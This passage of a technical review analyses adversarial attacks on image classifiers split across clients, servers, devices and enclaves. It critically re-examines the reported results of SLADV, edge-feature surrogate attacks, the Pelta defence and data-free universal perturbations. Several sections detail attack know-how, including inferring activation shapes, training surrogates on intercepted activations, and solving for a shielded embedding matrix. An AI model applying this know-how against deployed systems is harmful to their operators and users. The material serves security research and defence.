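Fan and colleagues conjecture that MobileNet is too simple to learn enough discriminative features, and that DenseNet's many skip connections carry errors from early layers to the last one. Differences in clean accuracy or in how the models were split could also explain the results. A model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of it, and Fan and colleagues don't report the clean accuracies of these models. They also give the sizes of the three parts only for ResNet18. If the clients held a smaller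 share of MobileNet or DenseNet, the depth results suggest that this would make the attack work better.

The experiments show that the attack is not limited to ResNet18, but every target was a CIFAR-10 classifier. Although Fan and colleagues cite medical diagnosis as a motivation for the attack, they did not test it on medical images or on any target trained on larger images.

### How large the effect is

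With 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, the model's clean accuracy is 78.12%, and the perturbations lower it by 29.86 points. Both figures come from the default setting, so they presumably describe the same model, which would then classify 48.26% of the perturbed images correctly. The same subtraction gives between 43% and 51% for the other three collections, while guessing would give 10%.

Accuracy fell by 29.86 percentage points from 78.12%, so at least 38% of the images that the model originally classified correctly must have changed to a wrong class. The true share may be higher, because any mistakes that the perturbations happened to correct would have made the drop smaller.

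This is a serious loss of reliability if the perturbations are hard to see. Their visibility depends on the scale and norm of the budget, and Fan and colleagues make neither clear. They say only that the limit is "usually" in the ∞-norm and do not give the range of the pixel values. The table converts a budget of 0.3 into the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image under four possible readings.

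| Norm | Pixel values | Change allowed per pixel value, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm | 0 to 1 | 77 |
| ∞-norm | −1 to 1 | 38 |
| ∞-norm | Standardised | About 19 |
| 2-norm | 0 to 1 | About 1.4, if spread evenly |

On the third reading, the network receives standardised images, made by subtracting the mean from the pixel values and dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation in CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.3 standardised units correspond to 0.075, or about 19 steps.

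A change of 77 steps is plainly visible, and random noise of that strength can badly disrupt a classifier trained on clean pictures, so a 30-point drop would be unimpressive. Under the 2-norm reading, the same drop from a single attack step would be remarkable. The wording and the use of one full-sized attack step make the ∞-norm more likely, but even the three ∞-norm readings differ by a factor of four.

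Three control experiments on the same target, with the same budget, would make the result much easier to interpret:

- Random noise would show how much accuracy the model loses without any knowledge of its layers.
- A white-box attack would show how much it loses when the attacker has F1, F2, F3 and the correct labels.
- Untrained or publicly available first layers, joined to the real F2, would show whether the server gains anything by training shadow layers on o1.

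Fan and colleagues report none of them. The first two would give a scale for the attack. If n is the drop from noise and w the drop from a white-box attack, then

(29.86 − n) / (w − n)

is the share of the possible adversarial effect that SLADV achieves. Suppose the white-box attack fooled the model on every image, so that w = 78.12. If noise had no effect, SLADV would achieve 38% of what is possible. If noise alone caused a drop of 20 points, it would achieve 17%, and if noise caused 29.86 points, it would achieve nothing.

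The target model is also weaker than usual. Its accuracy without tampering is about 81%, whereas the four CIFAR-10 classifiers that Sun and colleagues attacked averaged 93.74%. Short training is a likely cause. Fan and colleagues do not give the batch size, but with a typical 128 images per iteration, 3,000 iterations would be fewer than ten passes through the training data. A classifier trained for longer might be easier or harder to fool, so the figures may not apply to a model used in practice.

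### Replications and follow-up work

Fan and colleagues presented SLADV at ECAI 2023, a European conference on artificial intelligence. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published independent replication. *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024), another version of the paper on the Dullahan attack, describes research on backdoor and adversarial attacks against split learning as limited.

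The closest follow-up is AdvUSL, a 2024 attack by a different group. Khan and Michalas describe it as a targeted attack on U-shaped split learning in which the attacker trains a lightweight surrogate on a small amount of labelled data and learns to match intermediate activations with labels. According to Shabbir and colleagues, the attack becomes more effective when the attacker knows the clients' architecture, and the attacker's data need only have a distribution similar to the clients'. AdvUSL cannot confirm SLADV's results because its attacker has labels and pursues a different goal.

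Shabbir and colleagues also cite SLADV as evidence that attacks remain effective across all variants of split learning. Fan and colleagues measured SLADV only in the U-shaped variant, though they argue that it carries over to the vanilla one, where the server has more information. A vanilla server lacks only F1, so it could compute perturbations from the real loss instead of the cosine similarity, but SLADV's figures do not show how well that would work.

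## What intercepted activations add when the attacker holds no weights

SLADV's server has most of the target's weights but never sees an image together with the activations it produces. In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, Giulio Rossolini and colleagues instead consider an attacker who has none of the weights but can read the target's activations and knows which image produced them.

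The target is a trained model split between a device and the cloud, so the device sends the activations o1 to the cloud during inference. The attacker submits its own images, records o1 for each, and trains a complete surrogate model to reproduce those activations. It then computes perturbations on the surrogate.

### Recovering the shape of the activations

In an image classifier, o1 is usually a stack of C feature maps (the channels), each with H rows and W columns. The device flattens the stack into a list of d = C·H·W numbers before sending it. The attacker needs the shape to build layers with a matching output but sees only the list, whereas the server in SLADV already has the shape.

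Rossolini and colleagues recover the width from the fact that neighbouring positions in a feature map tend to vary together. In the flattened list, the position directly below another one comes W places later, so patterns repeat at intervals of W. The attacker finds this interval in four steps:

1. Collect the lists for a batch of images and compute their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of positions varies together.
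2. Average each row of the matrix to get one number, μᵢ, for each position i.
3. Compute the autocorrelation R(k) = Σ μᵢμᵢ₊ₖ for a range of shifts k.
4. Take the shift with the highest peak as W.

Suppose a feature map has four columns and the averages in every row are 1, 3, 3 and 1. Each row contributes 20 to R with no shift, then 16, 12 and 16 at shifts of one, two and three places. The contribution returns to 20 at a shift of four, which is the width of the map.

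The attacker can work out the height from the proportions of the input image, which convolutional networks usually preserve. The number of channels is then d/(HW). For example, if a square image produces a list of 8,192 numbers and the width is 8, the height is also 8 and there are 128 channels.

With 512 images, the estimated width was correct for every network and cut in the test. Smaller batches gave noisier peaks. The experiments used only square images. For other shapes, according to the study's preprint, the width alone does not determine the height or the number of channels, so the attacker also has to know the input's proportions.

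The attacker does not need the covariance matrix, since μᵢ is the covariance between the i-th number and the average of the whole list. Computing the matrix would take about 512 · d² multiplications, or 34 billion for lists of 8,192 numbers, which is manageable because the attacker can do it offline.

### Fitting another architecture to the activations

The attacker does not know the target's architecture, and its surrogate network may have no layer whose output has the same shape as o1. Rossolini and colleagues therefore cut the surrogate, a VGG16, at a chosen layer and insert two adapter blocks there. The first adapter converts the output of the early layers to the shape of o1, and the second converts it back to the shape that the later layers expect.

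The first adapter starts with a 1×1 convolution, which makes each output channel a weighted sum of the input channels at the same position. Converting 512 channels to 256 takes 131,072 weights. The convolution can also put the channels in the target's order. After a ReLU, further convolutions double or halve the height and width as needed, and interpolation corrects any remaining difference. The second adapter is a convolution followed by another interpolation.

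The surrogate's early layers and the first adapter together form the shadow input layers, F1′.

### Training on matched pairs

The attacker trains the whole surrogate to minimise

½‖F1′(x) − F1(x)‖² + ½L_out.

The first term is feature distillation, which compares the two networks on the same image. Unlike SLADV's similarity loss, it does not favour a constant output. The attacker can also measure how far F1′ is from F1 on held-out images, though close outputs do not guarantee the right gradients.

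The second term, L_out, depends on what the attacker knows about the target's output:

- If it sees the full list of probabilities, p, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where q is the surrogate's list. The divergence is zero when the lists agree.
- If it sees only the predicted class, it trains the surrogate to predict that class.
- If it sees no output, it uses the true labels of its images, which it has to know.

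Because the surrogate has output layers of its own, the attacker can use the ordinary loss gradient instead of feature displacement.

### How well the perturbations transfer

In the main experiments, Rossolini and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: VGG16, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2. They split the 10,000 test images into two halves with equal numbers from each class, using one to train the VGG16 surrogate from scratch and the other to evaluate the attacks. They cut both the surrogate and the targets at the second block, roughly halfway through the network.

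The table gives attack success rates for PGD with 20 steps and an ∞-norm budget of 8/255. The attacker computes these perturbations on the surrogate without querying the target. Most figures in the last column are sums of two rounded numbers, so they may be off by a point.

| Target | What the attacker sees of the output | Success (%), no activations | Success (%), with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
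| VGG16 | Probabilities | 55 | 96 |
| VGG16 | Predicted class | 47 | 96 |
| VGG16 | Nothing; uses true labels | 42 | 86 |
| ResNet56 | Probabilities | 61 | 96 |
| ResNet56 | Predicted class | 60 | 94 |
| ResNet56 | Nothing; uses true labels | 45 | 81 |
| MobileNetV2 | Probabilities | 63 | 97 |
| MobileNetV2 | Predicted class | 60 | 96 |
| MobileNetV2 | Nothing; uses true labels | 49 | 87 |

In this experiment, activations helped the attacker more than outputs did. Against each target, a surrogate trained on activations and true labels did better than one trained on the target's full probabilities alone. Activations also gave a large advantage at half the budget, raising success against ResNet56 from 27% to 66% for an attacker who saw the probabilities.

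The study does not specify whether the success rate includes images the target would have misclassified anyway. Classifiers of this kind typically get about 6% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, so including them could add a few points to every figure but would not explain the gap. The paper's text reports gains of 27 to 51 points at this budget, but its chart shows 34 to 49.

The activations may help so much because the attacker has little data. For each image, the target's output provides ten numbers and o1 provides thousands, all shaped by the target's training on a much larger collection. A surrogate without activations has to learn its features from 5,000 images. Training it on more images would probably narrow the gap, but the study does not test this. It also does not test an attacker whose images come from a different collection than the target's.

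The gains were smaller on SVHN, the collection of house numbers, where the surrogates learned from the target's probabilities and both networks were cut at the same block. At 8/255, adding activations raised success against VGG16 from 69% to between 86% and 94%, depending on the block. Success against a ResNet50 rose from 62% to between 73% and 79%. Against MobileNetV2, activations from the first block did not help (73%, compared with 74% without them), but those from the third raised success to 88%.

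The preprint attributes the largest gain, against ResNet56, to similarity between the surrogate's and target's architectures. The published version drops this explanation, and the table gives it little support. With activations and full probabilities, the VGG16 surrogate was about equally successful against all three targets, including the one with the same architecture.

### Attacks that also query the target

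An attacker who can query the target while preparing a perturbation can use the surrogate to decide what to try next. GFCS, one such attack, tries changes suggested by the surrogate's gradients and uses the target's scores to check whether each change helps. The next table shows its results for a 2-norm budget of 1.0, or about 4.6 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. Both surrogates learned from the target's probabilities, and the attack could make at most 100 queries per image.

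| Target | Success (%), no activations | Success (%), with activations | Average queries, no activations | Average queries, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.4 | 89.2 | 22.0 | 13.2 |
| ResNet56 | 69.6 | 96.7 | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7 | 89.1 | 21.7 | 9.8 |

Activations also improved a second query-based attack, SimBA-ODS. Its success rate against ResNet56 rose from 71.7% to 95.7%, and its average number of queries fell from 33.4 to 17.1.

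The query averages cover only successful attacks, so they are taken over different images for each surrogate, which can make the better surrogate look slower. For example, against MobileNetV2 at a budget of 0.25, successful attacks using a surrogate trained on true labels needed an average of 10.6 queries without activations and 13.3 with them. But the attacks succeeded on 20.7% of images without activations and 55.4% with them, and the additional images were probably harder.

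Rossolini and colleagues also tested attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation and at most 25 queries. In these tests, using activations reduced the average length of a successful GFCS perturbation against ResNet56 from 0.78 to 0.42, so the attacker could fool the target with changes that were harder to see.

These results seem to come from a small sample, because every success rate in the study's main table of query attacks corresponds to a whole number of images out of 92 or 93. The researchers may have started with 100 images and removed those that the target already misclassified. With a sample of this size, a rate of 69.6% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The 27-point difference for ResNet56 is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points between two settings could be.

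The averages also leave out the 5,000 queries that the attacker needs to collect activations for training. A surrogate that learns from the target's outputs needs the same number, while one that learns only from true labels needs no queries for training. The true-label setting is somewhat artificial for GFCS, though, because an attacker who sees the target's scores during the attack could also have recorded them for training.

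### Choosing where to cut the surrogate

The attacker does not know how deep the cut is in the target. Rossolini and colleagues trained surrogates for every combination of three cuts in the target and three in the surrogate. The table gives the results for PGD at 8/255 against ResNet56, with the surrogate's accuracy on clean images in brackets. Without activations, the success rate was 62%.

| Target's cut | Surrogate cut at block 1 | Surrogate cut at block 2 | Surrogate cut at block 3 |
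|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 70% (79.6%) | 61% (79.8%) | 47% (72.3%) |
| Block 2 | 79% (82.5%) | 91% (83.4%) | 86% (82.0%) |
| Block 3 | 17% (17.7%) | 44% (71.3%) | 84% (84.3%) |

The attack always worked best when the surrogate was cut at the same block as the target. A mismatch of one block sometimes did little harm, but a mismatch of two blocks made the attack weaker than an attack that used no activations. When the target was cut at block 3 and the surrogate at block 1, the surrogate could hardly classify clean images. One block of VGG16 is probably too shallow to reproduce features that the target computes in three, so the surrogate's later layers receive a poor approximation of them.

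The combination with both cuts at block 2 reached 91% here and 96% in the main experiment, so results may vary by several points from one training run to another.

Rossolini and colleagues suggest that an attacker train one surrogate for each possible cut and keep the one with the highest clean accuracy. This needs no further queries because the attacker can train every surrogate on the same recorded activations. Across the three targets, the rule picks the surrogate with the highest attack success in seven of nine cases. In the other two, the top two accuracies differ by 0.2 points or less, but the wrong choice lowers attack success by 8 or 9 points.

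Clean accuracy is a less useful guide than attack success to how much weight to give the activations. When the researchers varied the weights of the two loss terms, equal weights gave the best average attack success. Compared with training on outputs alone, clean accuracy improved only slightly and attack success much more. Two surrogates can therefore classify clean images about equally well but differ considerably in how well their perturbations transfer.

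### Who would have the matching images

The study's procedure requires the attacker to have each recorded o1 and the image x that produced it. Intercepting activations is therefore not enough, although the study often describes its attacker as someone who intercepts them. In the experiments, the attacker has these pairs because it submits the images itself.

In one of the study's two scenarios, a third party offers the split model as a service, and a customer with legitimate access to the activations uses them to attack other customers. The method fits this scenario well if customers can read o1 but not the weights on the device.

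In the other scenario, the device runs its layers in a hardware enclave, and the attacker extracts a little information through a side channel, such as a flaw in the processor. The channel is too slow to leak all the weights, but it may leak the activations or the key that encrypts them on their way to the cloud. Leaking the activations directly makes little sense for a network like VGG16. Up to the end of its second block, a standard VGG16 has about 260,000 weights and turns a CIFAR-10 image into 8,192 numbers. The attack uses 5,000 images, so the channel would have to leak about 160 times as many numbers as there are weights. Stealing the key is more plausible, since the attacker could then read all the traffic at normal speed.

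Even with the key, an eavesdropper sees other people's activations but not the images that produced them. If the device has a camera, the attacker could hold pictures in front of it, but the camera would change their lighting and scale, so the attacker would get only approximate pairs of images and activations.

The eavesdropper could also try to reconstruct the images. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Split to Share* that split inference exposes its intermediate features to such inversion attacks. *DIA* presents one that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the feature map. But a network that turns activations back into images usually has to learn from matched pairs of images and activations, so an attacker who could train one would often already have the pairs needed for feature distillation. Without pairs, the attacker would have to align whole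 collections of activations, as in Tu and colleagues' attack on cooperating vehicles.

### Compared with a server that holds F2

A service user with recorded activations and a server in split learning have almost complementary information.

| Information | SLADV's server | Service user in the edge-cloud study |
|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | F2, exactly | None |
| Activations o1 | From the clients' images, while F1 is still changing | From its own images, after training |
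| Image behind each o1 | No | Yes |
| Loss gradients at o2 | Yes, for the clients' images | No |
| Target's outputs | No | In some settings |
| Images from the target's task | Not required | 5,000 in the experiments |

The service user can imitate F1 more reliably than the server can, because it knows which image produced each recorded o1. Its image and o1 pairs also all come from the same finished network, whereas the server's records come from many successive versions of F1. However, the service user also has to learn replacements for F2 and F3, which requires labelled images or access to the target's outputs.

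The two studies differ in their targets, budgets, numbers of steps and measures of success, so they cannot be used to tell which attacker is stronger. The edge-cloud results show that an attacker can fool a classifier without any of its weights, given enough matched pairs and suitable images.

The two kinds of information would work well together, though neither study tests the combination. If a server in split learning could get a client to process a few hundred known images, it could train its shadow layers on matched pairs of images and activations, then join them to the real F2. In SLADV's default setting, the server would then have to imitate only two layers instead of a whole network.

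## How partial access compares with full white-box access

An attacker who replaces the missing layers with substitutes gets a gradient that differs somewhat in direction from the exact one. The angle between the two largely determines how much weaker the attack is than a full white-box attack.

### Gradient alignment

Let g be the target's exact input gradient, ∇ₓL, and let s be the gradient that the attacker computes on its surrogate. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by approximately g · δ. Under the 2-norm, the attacker does best by its own estimate if it moves a distance ε in the direction of s. The loss then rises by approximately

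ε (g · s) / ‖s‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and s. For a white-box attacker, θ is zero and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. The partial attacker therefore achieves a share cos θ of the white-box gain. The length of s has no effect.

Suppose an image has two pixels, g is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The length of g is 5, so the white-box attacker gains 0.50. The table also shows attackers who use only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by 0.1, as PGD and similar attacks do under the ∞-norm.

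| Attacker's gradient | cos θ | Rise in loss, 2-norm | Rise in loss, sign-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), exact | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The gradient (4, 3) has the wrong proportions but the right signs, so it works as well as the true gradient for a sign-based attacker. With (4, −3), the attacker gains 0.3 by moving the first pixel correctly but loses 0.4 by moving the second the wrong way, so the attack makes the classifier slightly more confident.

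A sign-based attacker achieves a fraction 1 − 2w of the white-box gain, where w is the share of g's total absolute value that belongs to pixel values with the wrong sign. Even a poor surrogate can therefore be much more useful than random signs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values that all matter equally, a surrogate with the right sign for 60% of them achieves 20% of the white-box gain. Random signs typically change the loss by about 1.8% of that gain, and they are as likely to lower it as to raise it.

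The attacker can also make up for a poor surrogate with a larger perturbation budget. As long as the linear approximation holds, an attacker who achieves 20% of the white-box gain needs five times the budget to raise the loss by the same amount. Comparing success rates at a large budget can make two very different gradients look equally good. Suppose the loss on an image has to rise by 1 before the class changes, and within the budget a white-box attacker can raise it by 10 and the partial attacker by 2. Both succeed. At a quarter of the budget, they raise it by 2.5 and 0.5, so only the white-box attacker succeeds.

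In SLADV, s is J1′ᵀJ2ᵀc, whereas g is J1ᵀJ2ᵀ∇L. The angle between s and g can be large even if the attacker has an exact copy of F2. In the example at the start, F1 swaps the two pixels and the attacker assumes that it does not, so s points in exactly the opposite direction to g. Fan and colleagues do not report the angle, although an experimenter who holds all three parts could measure it.

### When the first layers are missing

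In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut and colleagues ran the same attacks on the same models with and without Pelta, the enclave defence for federated learning. With Pelta in place, the attacker lacks only the first layers.

To hide J1, Pelta starts at the deepest layer the defender wants to protect and works back to the image, placing each layer's weights, outputs and local Jacobian in the enclave. It has to hide the weights as well as the Jacobians because the Jacobian of a linear layer is its weight matrix.

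The enclave hides only a small part of the model. For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, it cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by an embedding matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. These steps involve 1.34% of the model and need about 15 MB of protected memory. For BiT-M-R101x3, a large convolutional network, the enclave runs the first convolution and a padding step, which need only 65 KB.

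The attacker still has the exact loss gradient at the first exposed layer but must convert it into a change to the pixels. Queyrut and colleagues did this with a transposed convolution, an operation that expands a small grid of numbers into a larger one, using random, untrained weights.

They then attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model classified correctly. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of these images on which the attack fooled the model, first without the shield and then with it.

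| Target | FGSM | PGD | MIM | C&W | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.8 / 0.7 | 98.8 / 0.8 | 93.8 / 1.3 | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.4 / 8.8 | 100 / 3.8 | 99.7 / 2.7 | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 11.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5 / 7.2 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 96.7 / 2.1 | 100 / 3.1 | 100 / 10.1 |
| ResNet-56 | 76.1 / 24.4 | 100 / 18.7 | 100 / 4.1 | 100 / 4.8 | 100 / 42.9 |
| ResNet-164 | 70.0 / 21.3 | 100 / 17.3 | 100 / 3.7 | 100 / 4.0 | 100 / 40.0 |
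| BiT-M-R101x3 | 15.2 / 9.1 | 100 / 25.9 | 100 / 16.9 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 42.7 |

FGSM takes one sign-gradient step, and MIM adds momentum to PGD. APGD adapts its step size and can return to the best point it has found. These three attacks and PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. C&W balances the size of the perturbation against its effect and has no fixed budget.

PGD fooled every model on at least 97.9% of the images without the shield, but with it the rate fell to 0.8% for ViT-L/16 and 25.9% for BiT. The gap also depends on the attack. A single FGSM step fooled BiT on only 15.2% of the images even with full access, and on 9.1% with the shield, so knowing the first layers raised its success rate by only about six points. SLADV also takes a single step in its main experiments.

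The results on ImageNet were similar at twice the budget. Unshielded APGD fooled all four targets on every image, while shielded APGD fooled the two vision transformers on about 13% of images and the two BiT models on 27% and 33%.

#### Why a random substitute sometimes works

Queyrut and colleagues also tested random noise within the same budget, which fooled ViT-L/16 on 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images and BiT on 1.2%. Shielded PGD was hardly better than noise against ViT-L/16 but much better against BiT. Their explanation is that the gradient at BiT's first exposed layer still has the spatial layout of the image, so enlarging it shows roughly which regions matter. The transformer's hidden layer turns each patch into a list of numbers with no such layout.

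Knowing which region to change does not tell the attacker whether to make its pixels brighter or darker. Reversing the sign of every weight in the substitute also reverses the sign of s, so a perturbation that raised the loss now lowers it. An attacker who can measure the loss can discard steps that lower it. APGD does this by returning to the best point it has found, which may be why it was the strongest attack against every shielded model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

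APGD's settings also allowed 5,000 queries, whereas PGD took 20 steps. SLADV's server cannot measure the loss, so it cannot discard harmful steps as APGD does.

#### What a trained substitute could do

Queyrut and colleagues left two stronger attackers to future work: one that starts from the embedding matrices of publicly available models, and one that trains a network to imitate the hidden layers and backpropagates through it. They argue that an attacker has little time before the next version of the model arrives, and that imitation becomes harder as the enclave hides more layers. But Pelta hides very few layers, so its results may greatly overstate the protection.

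A calculation for ViT-L/16 suggests how little the attacker might need. The exposed layers cannot run without the enclave's output, so the attacker can presumably read that output for any image it submits. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, and the enclave multiplies them by the embedding matrix E. If the attacker subtracts the outputs for two images at the same position, the position vector cancels:

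(x₁ − x₂)E = z₁ − z₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the patches and z₁ and z₂ the outputs. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches. Five images of random noise give four independent differences at each position, or 784 equations for the 768 unknowns in each column of E. The attacker could solve them for E, which gives it J1 exactly and restores the full white-box attack.

The hidden layers of a ResNet are not linear, but each positive output is still a linear function of a few pixels, so similar equations apply. No experiment in the study tests this approach. It would not work for SLADV's server, which never has access to both an image and its o1.

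#### Shielding one of two models

Queyrut and colleagues also protected a pair of models, ViT-L/16 and BiT, one of which is picked at random to classify each image. They attacked the pair with SAGA, which uses a weighted sum of both models' gradients. When neither model had a shield, ViT-L/16 classified 28.1% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under this attack, and BiT 25.2%.

When only ViT-L/16 was shielded, its accuracy under attack rose to 99.2%, while BiT's fell to 0.3%. BiT's exact gradient dominated the summed gradient, and the resulting perturbations hardly affected the transformer. When both models were shielded, their accuracies were 99.5% and 98.5%, about the same as under random noise. Exact gradients from one architecture can thus be almost useless for attacking another.

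### When the later layers are missing

In *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues give the attacker the first layers and hide the rest. The attacker looks for a universal perturbation, a single δ that fools the model on most images. The attacker does not know the full list of classes but can pick one class and collect examples of it.

The attack has two stages:

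1. At each of several known layers l, the attacker trains a small classifier h_l to tell 50 images of the chosen class from 1,000 other images.
2. The attacker searches for a δ that makes these classifiers assign other images to the chosen class.

Each step of the search is

δ ← Clip_ε{δ + α · sign(Σ ∇h_l(x + δ) / ‖∇h_l(x + δ)‖)},

where the sum runs over a batch of images and all the chosen layers. Dividing each gradient by its length prevents one layer from dominating. The small classifiers replace the missing output layers, much as a shadow F3 would, but they need labels for only one class.

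The journal version of *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks* also covers an untargeted attack. The attack adapts CosUAP, which uses a cosine similarity loss, to the features at the known layers, so its objective resembles SLADV's. The next table gives the target models' accuracy on ImageNet under this attack, depending on how much of the backbone the attacker knows. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

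| Target | First quarter (%) | First half (%) | Three quarters (%) | Whole backbone (%) | White-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.62 | 2.58 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| ResNet50 | 0.68 | 2.58 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| VGG16 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 20.98 | 10.33 | 4.72 | 2.32 | 1.80 |

For three of the four models, an attacker with the first quarter of the backbone did about as well as one with the whole model. However, the white-box results come from a different attack algorithm, and the table does not state a budget. Because accuracy is already below 1%, the table also cannot show whether one attacker could have done as well with a smaller budget.

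The results are different when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The following table gives the percentage of images that the target network classified as brain coral.

| Target | First quarter (%) | First half (%) | Three quarters (%) | Whole backbone (%) | White-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 7.04 | 67.66 | 97.91 |
| ResNet50 | 0.14 | 10.27 | 38.63 | 90.17 | 94.30 |
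| VGG16 | 0.06 | 1.78 | 44.62 | 80.36 | 96.90 |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 0.16 | 7.78 | 40.94 | 74.51 | 89.22 |

An untargeted attacker can use any direction that leads out of the correct class, whereas a targeted one has to find the direction of a single class. The early layers provide little information about that direction. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues found that perturbations from early layers moved many images towards the same few classes, but usually not towards the target class.

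#### Models trained to resist the attack

A more informative comparison uses three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The researchers trained them to withstand universal perturbations of up to 8/255, then attacked them at 16/255. The table gives the study's results averaged over the ten classes.

| Target | Clean accuracy (%) | First quarter (%) | First half (%) | Three quarters (%) | Whole backbone (%) | White-box (%) |
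|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 | 55.5 | 39.6 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.4 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| VGG16 | 85.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 15.1 |

Here the budget is known and accuracy stays well above zero, so the results show how much each additional part of the model helps the attacker. An attacker with the first quarter of the model reduced accuracy about half as much as a white-box attacker did against ResNet50, and a little over 70% as much against the other two models.

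When the attacker held the whole backbone, the partial attack was slightly stronger than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could also run the partial attack, so full access cannot make an attacker weaker. The white-box attack in the table therefore did not make full use of its access, and the true gap between partial and full access is larger than the table shows.

#### How much depends on the attacker's choices

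The class the attacker chooses affects the result even when the attacker only wants errors. In tests on ViT-B, a vision transformer, the attacker had a budget of 16/255 and access up to the tenth of twelve blocks. Accuracy fell to 16.21% when the attacker chose brain coral but only to 42.12% when it chose warthog. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 76.1%, so the size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain either drop.

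The other images matter less. Replacing them with CIFAR-10 images, while keeping the 50 ImageNet examples of the chosen class, raised ResNet50's accuracy under attack by about 2 points when the attacker knew the first quarter of the backbone and by about 9 points when the attacker knew all of it. Unsuitable images may have weakened the attack more in later layers because features there are more specific to the training data.

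Using several layers and scaling their gradients usually strengthened the attack. At a budget of 10/255, doing both lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 19.51% to 10.25% when the attacker knew the whole backbone. But when the attacker knew half of ResNet50, accuracy was higher with both measures (28.96%) than with one of them alone (23.42%).

### An attack that needs no images

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) also considers an attacker who has only the first layers. Its attack, IntriUAP, uses no images or labels. It looks for the perturbation that the known layers amplify most.

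A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches some directions more than others. If W multiplies the first of two numbers by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, a perturbation of (0.1, 0) grows to (0.3, 0), while (0, 0.1) stays the same size. The direction that a layer stretches most is its top right singular vector, v. IntriUAP computes this vector for every known linear layer and then looks for

maximum over δ of Σ |δ_k · v_k|, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

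where δ_k is the perturbation as it arrives at layer k.

Yan and Tian justify this with a theorem about networks whose nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, never increase the distance between two inputs. In such a network, the total amplification cannot exceed the product of the linear layers' largest stretch factors. The actual amplification may be smaller, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Even a large change in the features may leave the predicted class unchanged.

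They measured the fooling ratio, the percentage of 50,000 ImageNet images whose predicted class changes, with a budget of 10 brightness steps.

| Part known | AlexNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 81.35 | 57.95 | 73.51 | 40.65 |
| First 50% | 90.01 | 67.10 | 78.62 | 56.20 |
| First 75% | 92.77 | 91.49 | 91.31 | 59.81 |
| All | 94.03 | 93.40 | 92.28 | 60.43 |

According to the abstract, the success ratio falls by only 4% when the attacker has half of the linear layers. This holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the ratio falls by about 26 points for VGG16 and 14 for VGG19. The average loss across the four networks is 12 points.

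It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to layers or parameters. The abstract uses layers, while the description of the experiment uses parameters. The difference is large for VGG16, which has almost 90% of its parameters in its last three layers, so the first quarter of its parameters would include every convolutional layer.

The same study's comparison includes a stronger white-box attack than the one in the last row. SGA-UAP, which uses the whole model and real training images, reached 98.36% against VGG16 and 92.12% against GoogLeNet. An attacker with half of GoogLeNet falls 36 points short of SGA-UAP, compared with 4 points short of the attack in the last row.

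A split learning server could compute the same singular vectors for F2, since they depend only on the weights. But to move o1 in one of those directions, it would have to find a suitable change to the pixels, which would still require F1 or a good imitation of it.

### When all the weights are missing

Two of the studies compare partial access with transfer from a different, complete model, and they reach different results.

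In the ImageNet experiments by Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, partial access was usually better than a surrogate model for untargeted attacks. Perturbations computed on MobileNetV2 reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 45.24%, and those computed on the closely related Wide-ResNet101 reduced it to 8.71%. An attacker with the first quarter of ResNet50 reduced its accuracy to 0.68%. For targeted attacks, a related surrogate could be better. Perturbations computed on Wide-ResNet101 made ResNet50 predict the chosen class on 59.87% of images, compared with 38.63% for an attacker who knew three quarters of ResNet50's backbone.

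Yan and Tian found that a complete surrogate could also outperform partial access to the target in untargeted attacks. A perturbation computed on VGG19 changed VGG16's prediction for 85.69% of images, while one computed on the first half of VGG16 itself did so for 67.10%. Even a perturbation computed on AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, did so for 71.14%. Partial access worked better when AlexNet was the target. A perturbation computed on the first quarter of AlexNet's layers changed its prediction for 81.35% of images, while none computed on another model exceeded 43.39%.

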